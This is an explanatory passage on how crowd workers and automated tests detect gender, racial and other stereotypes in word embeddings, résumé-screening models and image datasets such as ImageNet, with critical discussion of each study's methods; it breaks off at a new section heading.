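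In the workshop paper, crowd workers had helped with the debiasing itself. They suggested 438 words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, such as "manager" and "nurse". The researchers used 350 of these to teach a program which associations to reduce and kept the other 88 for testing. The variance of the test words' positions along the line from "he" to "she" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while randomly chosen words barely moved. The program had evidently learned something general about stereotyped words, since it had not been trained on the test words.

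To check hard debiasing, the researchers ran the generator again on the altered embedding and gave the new top 150 pairs to crowd workers. The number of stereotyped pairs fell from 29 (19%) to 9 (6%). With a threshold of five votes, it fell from 38 to 13. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same.

Much of the fall follows from the arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence from human reviewers than it looks. After neutralizing, two neutral words both have a gender component of zero, and so does the difference between them. The generator scores pairs by how closely their difference follows the gender direction, so every such pair scores zero. Nurse/surgeon therefore could not appear on the second list, even if the embedding still tied "nurse" closely to other stereotypically female jobs. As expected, each of the 150 pairs on the published list contains a word from the gender-specific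 list. This is true even of elephant/lion, because the researchers had classed "lion" as male.

In the second round of ratings, eight workers saw a stereotype in hostess/bartender and six saw one in maid/housekeeper. The program had exempted "hostess" and "maid", leaving them with a gender component because they are female by definition, but workers still found stereotypes in how the embedding paired them. The ratings could not test whether bias remained among the thousands of neutral words.

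### Bias that survived debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for this kind of bias. They started from the observation that neutralizing changes a word's relation to "she" and "he" but leaves most of its similarities to other words intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". If those words carry similar stereotypes, they remain grouped together even after their link to gender words is removed.

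Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men in the original embedding, leaving out words on the gender-specific list. They then used a program to sort the debiased vectors into two groups by closeness, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

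In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted whether a word had originally leaned male or female 88.88% of the time from the debiased vectors and 98.25% of the time from the original ones. Guessing would have been right half the time. They also tested an embedding from another team, which had tried to separate out gender during training instead of afterwards. The classifier's accuracy on that embedding was 96.53%.

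DirectBias could not have detected any of this, because neutralizing sets every neutral word's lean to zero. The crowd's check also missed it, because the generator that chose the pairs relied on the same gender direction. Nobody showed the workers the relevant associations, such as the one between "nurse" and "receptionist", so the miss was not their mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of such links and had shown that debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of jobs closest to "softball", but they had not measured how widespread the problem was.

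Automated tests therefore detected bias that this human review had missed. Gonen and Goldberg also applied WEAT to the debiased embedding and found that female and male names still had significantly different associations with family and career words, and with arts and mathematics words.

These groups survive debiasing, but that doesn't prove that every similarity within them is unfair. Before debiasing, the words that leaned most strongly male included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and those that leaned most strongly female included "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could group many of these by topic, such as sport or clothing, without relying on stereotypes. There is still a practical risk, and Gonen and Goldberg give the example of software that screens CVs and learns from biased past decisions. Even after debiasing, it would have many words that hint at an applicant's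 gender.

Du and colleagues also compared the debiased embedding with their word-association scores for 11,311 words. The correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.05 after hard debiasing. They conclude that some stereotype remains because 0.05 is still statistically significant, but with so many words even a trivial correlation would be. Their comparison again measures how close each word is to gender words, which is what debiasing was designed to change. It confirms that hard debiasing works well for its intended purpose, but provides little evidence about the groups that Gonen and Goldberg found.

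### Letting a user choose which words to move

*Teaching AI when to care about gender* (Powell, Sentz and colleagues, 2022) describes the Word Embedding Navigator, which lets a person decide word by word which vectors to change, whereas hard debiasing applies one rule to the whole vocabulary. The user searches for a word, looks at its neighbours in a list or diagram, and selects words to move closer together. The program adjusts their vectors immediately, so the user can search again and see the effect. Powell and colleagues designed the tool for people who know a collection well, such as its librarians.

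They tested it on four embeddings, each trained on about five years of *New York Times* articles. In one trial they moved words related to science closer to "she", "her" and "hers". In another they searched for "mary", selected the female names that came up, and moved them closer to "science" and "scientist". They then combined the two approaches. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for science and the arts. A positive score means science is more closely tied to men, and zero means no measured bias.

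| Articles from | Before | Pronouns moved | Names moved | Both | Hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1992–1996 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Moving names gave the lowest score for the first and last periods, and hard debiasing gave the lowest for the two in between. It is impressive that changing a handful of words can compete with a method that alters nearly the whole vocabulary. But the comparison favours moving names, because the researchers tied female words to science and then tested that same association. They did not check whether other stereotypes had changed, or whether groups of stereotyped words survived as they had in the Google News embedding.

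The trials also involved no outside users. The researchers chose the words themselves, guided by earlier studies of pronouns and names, so the results show what the tool can do, not how well others would use it. Powell and colleagues warn that users have their own implicit biases and might replace one stereotype with another. They recommend that users first take a test of their own associations, and that several people contribute where possible. They also doubt that the tool would scale to debiasing large embeddings, and present it as a way to explore them. The tool records every vector before and after each change, and the researchers hope this will eventually let users undo bad decisions.

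## Crowd workers match words to groups without seeing the model's answer

The crowd workers who rated the 2016 analogies saw the embedding's output before judging it, and every pair was about gender because the researchers had started from "she" and "he". Swinger and colleagues' algorithm instead lists associations for many groups at once, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand. Their crowd workers then matched words to groups without seeing how the embedding had matched them.

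### From a list of names to sets of three words

The algorithm needs only a word embedding and a list of names. The researchers took first names from US Social Security records for 1938 to 2017 and kept those that appeared at least 1,000 times, which cover more than 99% of the people in the records. Some names have other meanings, so the vectors for "May" and "Virginia" mostly reflect a month and a state. To remove such names, the researchers trained a classifier to tell names from common words and dropped the 20% of names that the classifier scored as least like names.

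The software sorts the remaining names into 12 groups by k-means clustering. This method places 12 centres among the vectors, assigns each name to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its names' vectors, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories in the same way. Many categories are recognisable topics, such as food, family, jobs and crime. The researchers chose the numbers 12 and 64, and the clustering determined what each group and category contained.

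An average category holds about 470 words. The algorithm assigns each of them to the name group with the closest centre, and then picks the three words with the strongest tie to each group. For a name group X and a word w in category A, the strength of the tie is

score = (average of X − average of all the groups) · (w − average of A)

Subtracting the averages removes what all the names share and what all the words in the category share. In the toy embedding, "she" and "he" can stand for two groups of names, and "nurse" and "engineer" can form a category of jobs. The names average (0, 0.6) and the jobs average (0, 0.8). After subtraction, "she" becomes (0.8, 0) and "nurse" becomes (0.6, 0), so their score is 0.48. "Engineer" scores 0.48 with "he" and −0.48 with "she".

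Adding up the groups' scores extends WEAT to any number of groups:

g = sum over all groups of (average of Xᵢ − average of all the groups) · (average of Aᵢ − average of A)

Here Aᵢ is the set of words tied to group Xᵢ. The toy total is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, half the WEAT score of 1.92 for the same four words. For two groups of equal size, the totals differ only by a factor that depends on the number of names. The original test would require 66 separate comparisons for 12 groups. The extended version handles all the groups together, accepts groups of different sizes and gives each the same weight. It also scores each group separately, so a reader can see which association produced a large total. The scores are still relative, because a word counts as tied to a group if it is closer to that group than to the others on the list. A different list of names could therefore change the result.

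### Testing the links by random rotation

Anyone who picks the best three words out of dozens will find some that look close to a group, even if names and words are unrelated, so Swinger and colleagues needed to know how close the best three would be by chance. The names can be pictured as pins on a globe and the words as pins on a glass shell around it. Turning the shell at random changes which words lie near which names but preserves the distances among the names and among the words. If the names and words are related, the links in the original arrangement should be stronger than those after a random turn.

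The software performs 10,000 such rotations in the embedding's 300 dimensions. To keep the comparison fair, it picks the best three words again after each rotation, since the real words were also the best of many. The p-value is roughly the share of rotations that score at least as high as the real words. If 3 of the 10,000 do, the p-value is about 0.0004.

With 12 groups and 64 categories, there are up to 768 tests, and about 38 of them would pass a plain 5% threshold by chance. As Bommasani and colleagues did with their hiring data, the researchers limited the expected share of false alarms to 5%, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The Google News embedding had 235 significant links, of which about 12 at most should be false alarms.

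A false alarm here means only a link that random rotation could easily produce. Random rotation destroys every alignment between names and words, including any that comes from word frequency alone, so a link can pass the rotation test without reflecting what writers said about a group. For one comparison in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) trained an embedding on shuffled text, where each word keeps its frequency but loses its context. With one training method, the shuffled text reproduced 91% of a geometric pattern that might otherwise have looked like evidence of structure in the language.

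Name frequency has misled researchers who used WEAT. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues analysed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. An area's WEAT score for anti-Black bias correlated with five other measures, including white residents' racial attitudes and residential segregation. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after they accounted for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones. Negative words tend to be rarer than positive words, and embeddings tend to place rare words near each other. WEAT can therefore score names as unpleasant because few people in an area mention them.

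Swinger and colleagues did not check for this effect. Frequency probably doesn't explain why an embedding ties "kosher" and "hummus" to Israeli names, but it might explain some of the less obvious links.

### Groups that nobody specified

The researchers looked up the gender, birth year and race associated with each name only after the software had formed the groups. The table shows eight of the 12 groups from the Google News embedding, each with the five names that represented it in the crowd experiment.

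| Names shown to workers | Female at birth | Average birth year | Largest racial or ethnic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee, Lynnea, Zoe, Erika | 98% | 1983 | 89% White |
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna, Mattie, Marylynn | 98% | 1968 | 84% White |
| Mia, Keva, Hillary, Penelope, Savanna | 85% | 1982 | 69% White, 11% Asian |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn, Cj, Kaylei | 78% | 1993 | 95% White |
| Kamal, Nailah, Kya, Maryam, Rohan | 65% | 1991 | 56% White, 32% Asian |
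| Miguel, Deisy, Violeta, Emilio, Yareli | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic, 21% White |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon, Davonta, Demetrius | 5% | 1984 | 59% White, 32% Black |
| Keith, Gabe, Alfred, Shane, Stan | 4% | 1976 | 86% White |

The groups differ in gender, age and race at the same time. Two consist almost entirely of women's names and are mostly White, but their average birth years are 15 years apart. Someone planning a test of gender bias would probably have listed Amanda and Janice together. Another group contains Yael, Moses, Shai and about 120 other names that are evidently Israeli. In Microsoft's *What are the biases in my data?*, Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, recalls being surprised to find this group because the Jewish population is so small. It included the names of several of his relatives.

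These results depend partly on giving every name equal weight, however many people have it. When the researchers used a sample in which common names appeared more often, the groups became less varied and mostly split by gender and age. A whole group could consist of people named Michael.

### The matching task

Swinger and colleagues tested the 12 categories with the strongest links in each of three embeddings. They showed US crowd workers the significant three-word sets from one category, along with the name groups these words belonged to. The workers matched each set to a group according to society's stereotypes, regardless of their own beliefs. At least 18 workers completed each test, and the researchers counted the group with the most votes as the crowd's answer.

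In pilot experiments, many workers did not recognise the names. The researchers therefore added a qualification exam with 36 names, three from each group, and paid a bonus for each name matched to the right group. A worker who guessed would get about three right. Workers had to get more than half right to continue, and 37% passed. In the main task, they earned a bonus when their answers agreed with those of most other workers.

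Swinger and colleagues used a matching task because they were concerned that workers who were shown a pairing and asked whether it was a stereotype, as in the 2016 study, would find reasons to agree. People can think of a connection between the colour red and almost any group once they see the two paired. In a matching task, the worker has to choose red for one group over all the others, without a suggested answer to defend. The task also has a known chance rate, unlike a yes-or-no question. If workers say yes to 60% of pairings, the researcher cannot tell how many of those answers come from a general readiness to agree.

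One set of words in the jobs category was "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman". Workers chose from the eight groups of names in the table, and most often picked Janice, Jeanette, Lenna, Mattie and Marylynn, the same group the embedding had matched to those words. A random guess would have matched the embedding one time in eight. The researchers describe half of the groups as majority female, but in their own figures six of the eight are more than 50% female, two of them by modest margins.

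Gender alone was therefore not enough to find the answer. A worker who recognised the words as female and picked at random among the four most female groups would have been right one time in four. Age may have helped, since the Janice group has the earliest average birth year of those four and "homemaker" sounds more like a woman of an earlier generation than like Kayla. A worker who had already matched another set, "hostess, cheerleader, dietitian", with the Amanda group also had fewer plausible groups left for the nurse. Because workers could eliminate groups in this way, the answers within a test depend on each other, and one confident match can improve several others.

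### How often the crowd and the embeddings agreed

| Embedding | Trained on | Significant links | Crowd chose the same group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | Web pages | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | Web pages | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The crowd's answer matched the embedding's for 65% of the links. Workers had 8.1 groups to choose from on average, so random guessing would have matched about 12%. This is strong evidence that the algorithm's top results are mostly associations people recognise, and more convincing than a similar share of yes votes would be.

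The crowd's answer could still be the choice of a minority of workers. With 18 workers and eight options, a group can win with four votes, and Swinger and colleagues do not report the margins. The results also cover only the strongest 12 of the 64 categories. For Google News, these made up about a third of the significant links, and the crowd might have recognised fewer of the rest.

Agreement also doesn't mean a link is harmful, since a worker can match "tortillas, salsa, tequila" with the largely Hispanic group from general knowledge of food. The researchers asked 13 to 15 workers to rate links from 1 (inoffensive or random) to 7 (possibly very offensive). The words from Google News rated most offensive included "illegal immigrant" and "drug trafficking", which the embedding associated with the largely Hispanic group.

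The paper does not explain what average rating made a link count as offensive, or whether the percentages cover all the links tested or only those that workers rated. If they cover all the links tested, about half of the matched links in every embedding counted as offensive. GloVe's lower figure would then reflect fewer matched links rather than milder associations.

Workers rated only the links that the crowd had matched correctly. This saved effort on links that might be random, but it left out any offensive association that the crowd did not recognise, so an engineer who used the ratings to decide what to fix would miss it.

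Some readers found the results unpleasant even in draft form. Swinger and colleagues had printed the names and words in the same table, and other colleagues pointed out that this could be especially offensive to people who found their own name above a column of slurs or crimes. The published version puts the names and words in separate tables, so readers can choose whether to look up the names.

### Links that remained after gender debiasing

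Swinger and colleagues also ran the algorithm on Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased version of the Google News embedding. The names still separated by gender, with one group 99% female and another 5%. But the most strongly gendered groups had far fewer significant links than before, and the two most male groups had none.

The researchers suggest that finding little or no bias could justify using an embedding. There is good reason to be cautious about that, because the algorithm looks only for links between names and words. It can miss the groups of stereotyped words that Gonen and Goldberg found in the debiased embedding.

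Racial associations also survived the debiasing, which targeted only gender. In the original embedding, the algorithm matched "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault" with a group of names that was 5% female and 32% Black. In the debiased embedding, it matched the same phrases with a group that was 49% female and 49% Black. Removing the gender component seems to have brought Black women's and men's names together while leaving the link to violent crime in place. Crowd workers did not evaluate any links from the debiased embedding, so this comparison relies only on the algorithm's output.

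### Proxies that work without names

Deleting names from job applications may not avoid these associations, because other details can act as proxies, meaning they help a prediction mainly by revealing a person's group. In the Google News embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Software that matches applicants to jobs could therefore recommend different work depending on which sport is in someone's profile.

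To see how common this was, Swinger and colleagues took two name groups and two categories at a time. They counted a potential indirect bias whenever

(hostess − cab driver) · (volleyball − cornerback) > 0

with each word standing for a set of three. "Hostess" and "volleyball" are tied to one name group, and "cab driver" and "cornerback" to another. A positive result means that the step from one group's words to the other's runs in a similar direction in both categories. The names themselves don't appear in the calculation.

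The result was positive for 99% of 2,713 combinations in word2vec, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe. If the directions were unrelated, about half would be positive. The high percentages partly follow from how the algorithm chose the words. It picked "hostess" and "volleyball" because both are associated with the same names, so they are probably associated with each other too. Any value above zero counts as positive, however small. Some combinations are also harmless, such as "volunteer" and "volunteers", which are close because of their meanings. The results show that deleting names leaves related patterns in the embedding, but they don't measure how much those patterns would affect anyone's job prospects.

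*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated hiring decisions, using 4,100 résumés without names, created for jobs in Singapore. Most had an extra section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models identified both ethnicity and gender accurately, with F-scores above 0.9. The languages alone were almost enough to identify ethnicity. Identifying gender took several weaker clues, and one model's F-score for gender rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.98 with all four kinds of information.

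Eighteen models then compared each résumé with a version that lacked the extra section. The gap in win rates between the most and least favoured groups averaged about 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men did best, and Indian candidates did worst. Some of this gap may not come from ethnicity or gender, because activities such as a robotics club might suggest a useful skill. But in a separate test on four models, the résumés differed only in the stated language, which none of the jobs required, and the Chinese version won most often in all four. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés might produce smaller gaps.

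Descriptive wording can have a similar effect. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate salaries for candidates with identical work histories. In an experiment with 300 résumés, they separated the effect of descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic" from that of names, titles and pronouns. Wording associated with men raised the estimate for all four models, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Names, titles and pronouns had a less consistent effect. In the main experiment, which combined all the cues, the male versions received estimates 1% to 3% higher. Removing only the names would leave part of this modest difference in place.

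Names can also help to reduce bias. *What's in a Name?* (2019) describes a way to train a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The method discourages predictions from varying with the embedding of the person's name. This reduced both race and gender bias, and the program still identified the right occupation almost as often. Nobody had to specify the groups, because the name embeddings already contained the relevant patterns. An organisation that deletes names before training can't use this method.

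### How the bonus and the exam shape the answers

Paying workers to agree with each other affects which stereotypes they report. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that games in which two people earn more when their answers match can reliably draw out what the players know in common, but not everything each player knows. For example, someone who sees a picture of a woodcock may type "bird" in case the other player doesn't know the species. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes these schemes as disguised guessing games in which the best strategy is to guess the majority's opinion.

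This is partly an advantage in a study of stereotypes, because a stereotype is by definition a widely held belief. Workers also never saw the embedding's answer, so the bonus could not steer them towards it. But a worker who knew of a stereotype that circulates mainly within one community would have earned more by choosing the obvious answer. The agreement rates therefore show how well the embeddings match the best-known stereotypes, but provide little evidence about lesser-known ones.

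The exam has a similar effect, since nearly two-thirds of the workers who took it did not qualify. It screened out workers who might have made wrong matches only because they had never heard of the names. The 65% therefore describes people who know names from many groups, and they may also know more stereotypes than the general public. The paper does not report who passed. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,026 people about 600 full names. Respondents identified the intended race for 85% of names from their own group but only 71% of names from other groups. White respondents identified 68% of non-White names, while non-White respondents identified 75% of White names. An exam on names could therefore change the racial make-up of the panel, although nobody has checked whether this one did.

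People also infer more than race and gender from names. Crabtree and colleagues' respondents judged people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names, and expected people with Hispanic or Black names to have less education and lower incomes. Workers who match a word such as "undocumented" with a group of names may be responding to ideas about citizenship or class as well as ethnicity.

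### Groups the algorithm cannot see

The algorithm can find a group only if its members have distinctive names. Even when the researchers increased the number of clusters, no cluster of first names represented Asian Americans, possibly because many Asian Americans have first names that are common among other Americans. When the researchers used surnames, the algorithm found a largely Asian group that included Yu, Feng and Nakamura. The researchers also doubt that their method can capture bias against non-binary people, whose names may not be distinctive. However, the algorithm did produce some terms related to transgender people that the crowd workers recognised as stereotypes.

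Other groups appear only in combination. One cluster of surnames mixes names from South Asia, the Middle East and West Africa, including Lal, Vora, Haddad, Mensah and Omer. A dozen clusters built from US names are far too coarse to separate one caste from another, although Swinger and colleagues had used caste as an example of a bias that an American expert might overlook. Their algorithm doesn't require anyone to name the groups, but someone still has to supply a suitable list of names and decide how many groups to form.

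### When the crowd disagrees with the embedding

Crowd workers chose a different group than the embedding did for about a third of the links. Some of these links may be false alarms, caused by chance or by a side effect such as name frequency. In other cases, workers may have been unable to tell the groups apart. One GloVe group was represented by Brenda, Katie, Janette, Liza and Debra, and another by Patrica, Caren, Mikala, Cherise and Lorine. Both are over 90% female and nearly 90% White, with average birth years a year apart. If the embedding tied some words to Brenda's group and the workers chose Patrica's, they might still have recognised the stereotype. Overlaps like this could partly explain GloVe's low agreement rate of 48%.

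A mismatch can also come from a real association that the crowd doesn't know about. Such associations are the most valuable results for an algorithm that looks for unfamiliar biases, but the agreement rate counts them the same as random errors. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025), a later paper on language models, found hundreds of associations for each demographic identity in text that models wrote. Some linked Black characters with entrepreneurs, which goes beyond the stereotypes people usually anticipate. Workers paid to match the majority would have little reason to choose such a pairing, even if the model produced it often.

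Agreement can also be misleading. In the study of tweets, the apparent anti-Black bias varied with how often the names appeared. If van Loon and colleagues had asked a crowd which names society associates with unpleasant words, many workers might well have chosen the Black names because the prejudice is familiar. Their answers would then have matched the formula's result, but for a different reason. A matching task can show that people recognise an association, but finding out how it got into the embedding requires examining the text.

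## Asking people to find bias in datasets

People can also examine the data before anyone builds a model from it, when a team can still add, remove or relabel examples instead of altering a finished model. Much of this work concerns photographs, in which stereotypes are harder for software to find than in a table of word vectors.

### Guessing what a dataset might contain

Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, tested whether crowd workers could anticipate stereotypes that a research team had overlooked. The 2016 study of word embeddings had asked workers only about gender, and Hu and Strout wanted to cover race, class and anything else that came to mind. They said they were building an image dataset and asked each worker on Mechanical Turk for three stereotypes the dataset should avoid. The workers had to guess because they never saw any images.

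In the first task, workers chose a category from a menu (gender, race, class or other) and typed a stereotype. Many answers were vague or only one word long, such as "emotional", and one worker entered "NO IDEA" three times. For the second task, the researchers removed the menu and asked for situations that a photograph could show, with a short explanation of each. They also listed some obvious stereotypes to avoid.

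| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 174 | 148 |
| Average time | 188 seconds | 377 seconds |
| Answers shorter than three words | 16% | 5.4% |
| Suggestions about gender | 212 (41%) | 105 (26%) |
| Suggestions about race | 170 (33%) | 157 (39%) |
| Suggestions about class | 115 (22%) | 25 (6%) |
| Other suggestions | 25 (5%) | 120 (29%) |

The answers improved, although some of the extra time must have gone into writing the explanations. The menu also seems to have shaped the first set of answers, since few workers thought of "class" once it was no longer on the screen. The "other" group grew to include stereotypes about sexuality and disability, but also useless entries such as "Waiting in line for coffee". The comparison is approximate, because workers chose the categories in the first task and the researchers assigned them in the second.

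Some workers repeated the listed stereotypes they had been told to avoid. The list included an Asian person studying or doing math, and in the second task's suggestions about Asian people, "study" appeared eight times and "math" seven. The list may have prompted these suggestions.

The workers came from 17 countries and spoke 24 languages, but 75% lived in the United States, 73% were White and 68% were women. A few of the less obvious suggestions clearly drew on personal experience. One worker described people scolding a left-handed person for using machinery incorrectly. Another wrote that women may not go out after 8 p.m. Hu and Strout say this belief has faded in most of Western culture but still matters for a dataset meant to represent many societies.

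However, workers' backgrounds did not predict who would be helpful. The 44 workers who gave the best answers to the first task resembled the rest. Of those 44, 68% were women and 63% lived in the United States. The first task also produced few stereotypes about White people, which Hu and Strout suspected was because most of the workers were White. That can't be the whole explanation, because a similar mix of workers gave more varied answers about White people in the second task.

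Hu and Strout conclude that the crowd showed "modest abilities", and they would not yet recommend their method to others. They had to read through hundreds of common or useless answers to find the rare good one. But they paid workers five cents per task, or about 96 cents an hour for the first task and 48 cents for the second, based on average completion times. Better pay might have produced more careful answers, so the study is weak evidence of what a well-paid crowd could do.

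### Looking for patterns in samples of images

*Crowdsourcing Detection of Sampling Biases in Image Datasets* (2020) describes a workflow in which people look at the actual images. It separates noticing a pattern, confirming it, and judging whether it is a bias. *A survey on bias in visual datasets* (2021) explains the three steps with the example of a dataset whose airplanes are all white:

1. A worker sees a batch of images and writes a question and answer about something they have in common, such as "What colour are the airplanes?" and "White".
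2. Workers answer the collected questions for different batches, which helps to rule out patterns that occurred in one batch by coincidence.
3. Workers judge whether the resulting statement, such as "airplanes are white", is true of the real world. If it isn't, the pattern counts as a bias in the dataset.

The researchers tried this on artificial datasets that they had deliberately biased and on real datasets widely used in computer vision. They report that the crowd detected biases in both. The artificial datasets are the more informative test because the researchers knew which biases the crowd should find. Kalananthan, Kichutkin and colleagues (2024), in *MindSet*, credit the workflow with finding both known and previously unknown biases, but describe the study as small.

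According to Kalananthan and colleagues, workers in the second step give an answer only if it fits at least half of the images, and otherwise skip the question. This rule favours patterns that run through the whole dataset over those that affect one group. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women but only 20% of the men appear in kitchens. A random batch of ten images would contain four kitchens on average, so most workers would skip the question "Where are the people?" A batch showing only women would contain six on average, so workers would usually report the pattern. But only someone who already suspected a gender bias would think to separate the women's images first.

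The survey warns that the third step "heavily relies upon workers' backgrounds and biases". In the embedding studies, workers could report a stereotype whether or not they believed it. In this step, a worker who believes a stereotype will call the biased pattern accurate, and the dataset will pass. For example, if most workers assume that nearly all nurses are women, they won't object to a dataset that shows almost no male nurses.

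Kalananthan and colleagues turned the workflow into a public web tool that works with any image dataset. To avoid influencing workers, they left out the suggestions that the 2020 study had shown them. They demonstrated the tool with a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs but filled its database with dummy answers, so the demonstration does not show how well people find biases.

When a team already knows which groups matter, it can ask workers a narrower question. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) uses crowd workers to check whether a dataset adequately covers a given group, such as women. Its algorithm repeatedly splits the problem into smaller ones. The paper's example of the older workflow is finding that all the airplanes face right, which this method would not reveal unless someone had thought to ask about it.

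### The "person" categories in ImageNet

ImageNet, one of the most influential datasets in computer vision, contains about 14.2 million images illustrating 21,841 concepts. Its creators took the concepts from WordNet, the dictionary that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their list of gender-specific words. They then searched the web for images of each concept and had crowd workers click on those that showed it. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories that describe people.

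People had therefore already checked these images, but they did so one category at a time and answered a question that encouraged them to say yes. A search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume, because search engines favour distinctive pictures. A worker could reasonably accept each picture, although nobody can tell most Bahamians' nationality from a photograph. A model trained on the accepted images would learn to associate "Bahamian" with the costume.

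Yang and colleagues first looked for offensive labels. ImageNet's creators had removed entries that WordNet marked as offensive, but slurs remained. Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged any label that was offensive in itself or could cause offence when applied to someone in a photograph. Earlier research had usually asked people to rate offensiveness on a scale, but these students were to flag a label over even a slight concern. They flagged 1,593 labels, including slurs but also "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon". Yang and colleagues do not report how often the students agreed.

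The researchers then had crowd workers rate how easily they could picture each remaining label, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They mixed in 20 labels with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "Utopian", and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. For each label, they collected ratings until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the earlier average, which took about nine ratings. They recommended training models only on labels that averaged at least 4.

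| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All "person" categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Not flagged as offensive or sensitive | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Also easy to picture (4 or higher) | 158 | 133,697 |

Fewer than 6% of the categories passed both checks. The researchers chose the cutoff of 4 and invite others to change it. This cutoff excludes "bookworm" (3.77) and keeps "cashier" (4.20).

Some ratings show that the question did not quite match its purpose. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5 and "sister" 4.6, probably because many people can easily picture their own. But nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is someone's sister. Workers also gave low ratings to words they didn't know. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues borrowed the question from psychology, where researchers use it to study words. They acknowledge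 that asking whether a photograph can show the concept would have suited a dataset better.

These ratings would have been hard to replace with an automated check. The researchers trained an image classifier on 143 of the categories and compared its accuracy with the workers' scores. Accuracy was higher for labels that were easy to picture (63.8%) than for the others (53.0%), but the correlation between accuracy and score was only 0.23. Judged by accuracy alone, "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, would have looked like one of the better categories. The classifier recognised it 89% of the time, but the category's images were mostly of ancient artefacts, some with no people in them, and these are easy to tell apart from photographs of people.

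Crowd workers also recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images from 139 of the surviving categories. On average, only 6.2% of the images in a category showed someone with dark skin. The share was much higher for "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%), as a stereotype would suggest. It was also high for "first lady" (51.9%), but only because most of those photographs were of Michelle Obama. People can tell these cases apart by looking at the images, but not from the percentages alone.

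Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the labels for individual images, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress the person in the photograph. They planned instead to let users request a more balanced selection of images.

Such labels can also introduce bias. *A survey on bias in visual datasets* describes another face dataset, for which three workers judged each person's race, gender and age group. If all three disagreed, three more workers tried, and the creators discarded the image if those three also disagreed. According to the survey, this could remove people from groups that workers find hard to classify, even though the dataset was meant to be balanced.

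### Judging group differences from charts

Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, tried a similar idea with numerical data. They plotted salary data as red and blue dots, one colour for each group, and removed the axis labels so that viewers would not know what the chart was about. Students and colleagues then answered yes or no to questions such as "Are Groups Red and Blue different?"

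The paper says that these judgments "reliably correlate with known bias cases", but it gives neither the number of participants nor the share who saw a difference in each chart. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate how often participants agreed with the statistical tests. The researchers compared men's and women's salaries in four groups, defined by age and experience. The difference was statistically significant only among older and more experienced employees (p = 0.036), and the researchers report that participants often flagged the chart for this group.

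Even that one match is doubtful. With four tests, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold by luck is nearly one in five. This result would not be significant after the correction for false alarms that Swinger and colleagues used. The paper also prints the same eight numbers in two tables, once as average salaries and once as a model's prediction errors, so at least one table must be wrong.

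Tupakula and Shamsuddin accept a human judgment only if a statistical test confirms it, so people can never find a difference that the test missed. The test also takes only a fraction of a second to run on the same data. The researchers suggest that the method could help when information such as gender is unavailable, but colouring the dots on a chart that compares men and women requires knowing each person's gender.

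Participants reported a difference more often when asked whether they noticed one than when asked whether the groups looked similar. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because they did not vary the wording in a fully controlled way, but it fits the concern that led Swinger and colleagues to use a matching task.

### Test sets written by crowds

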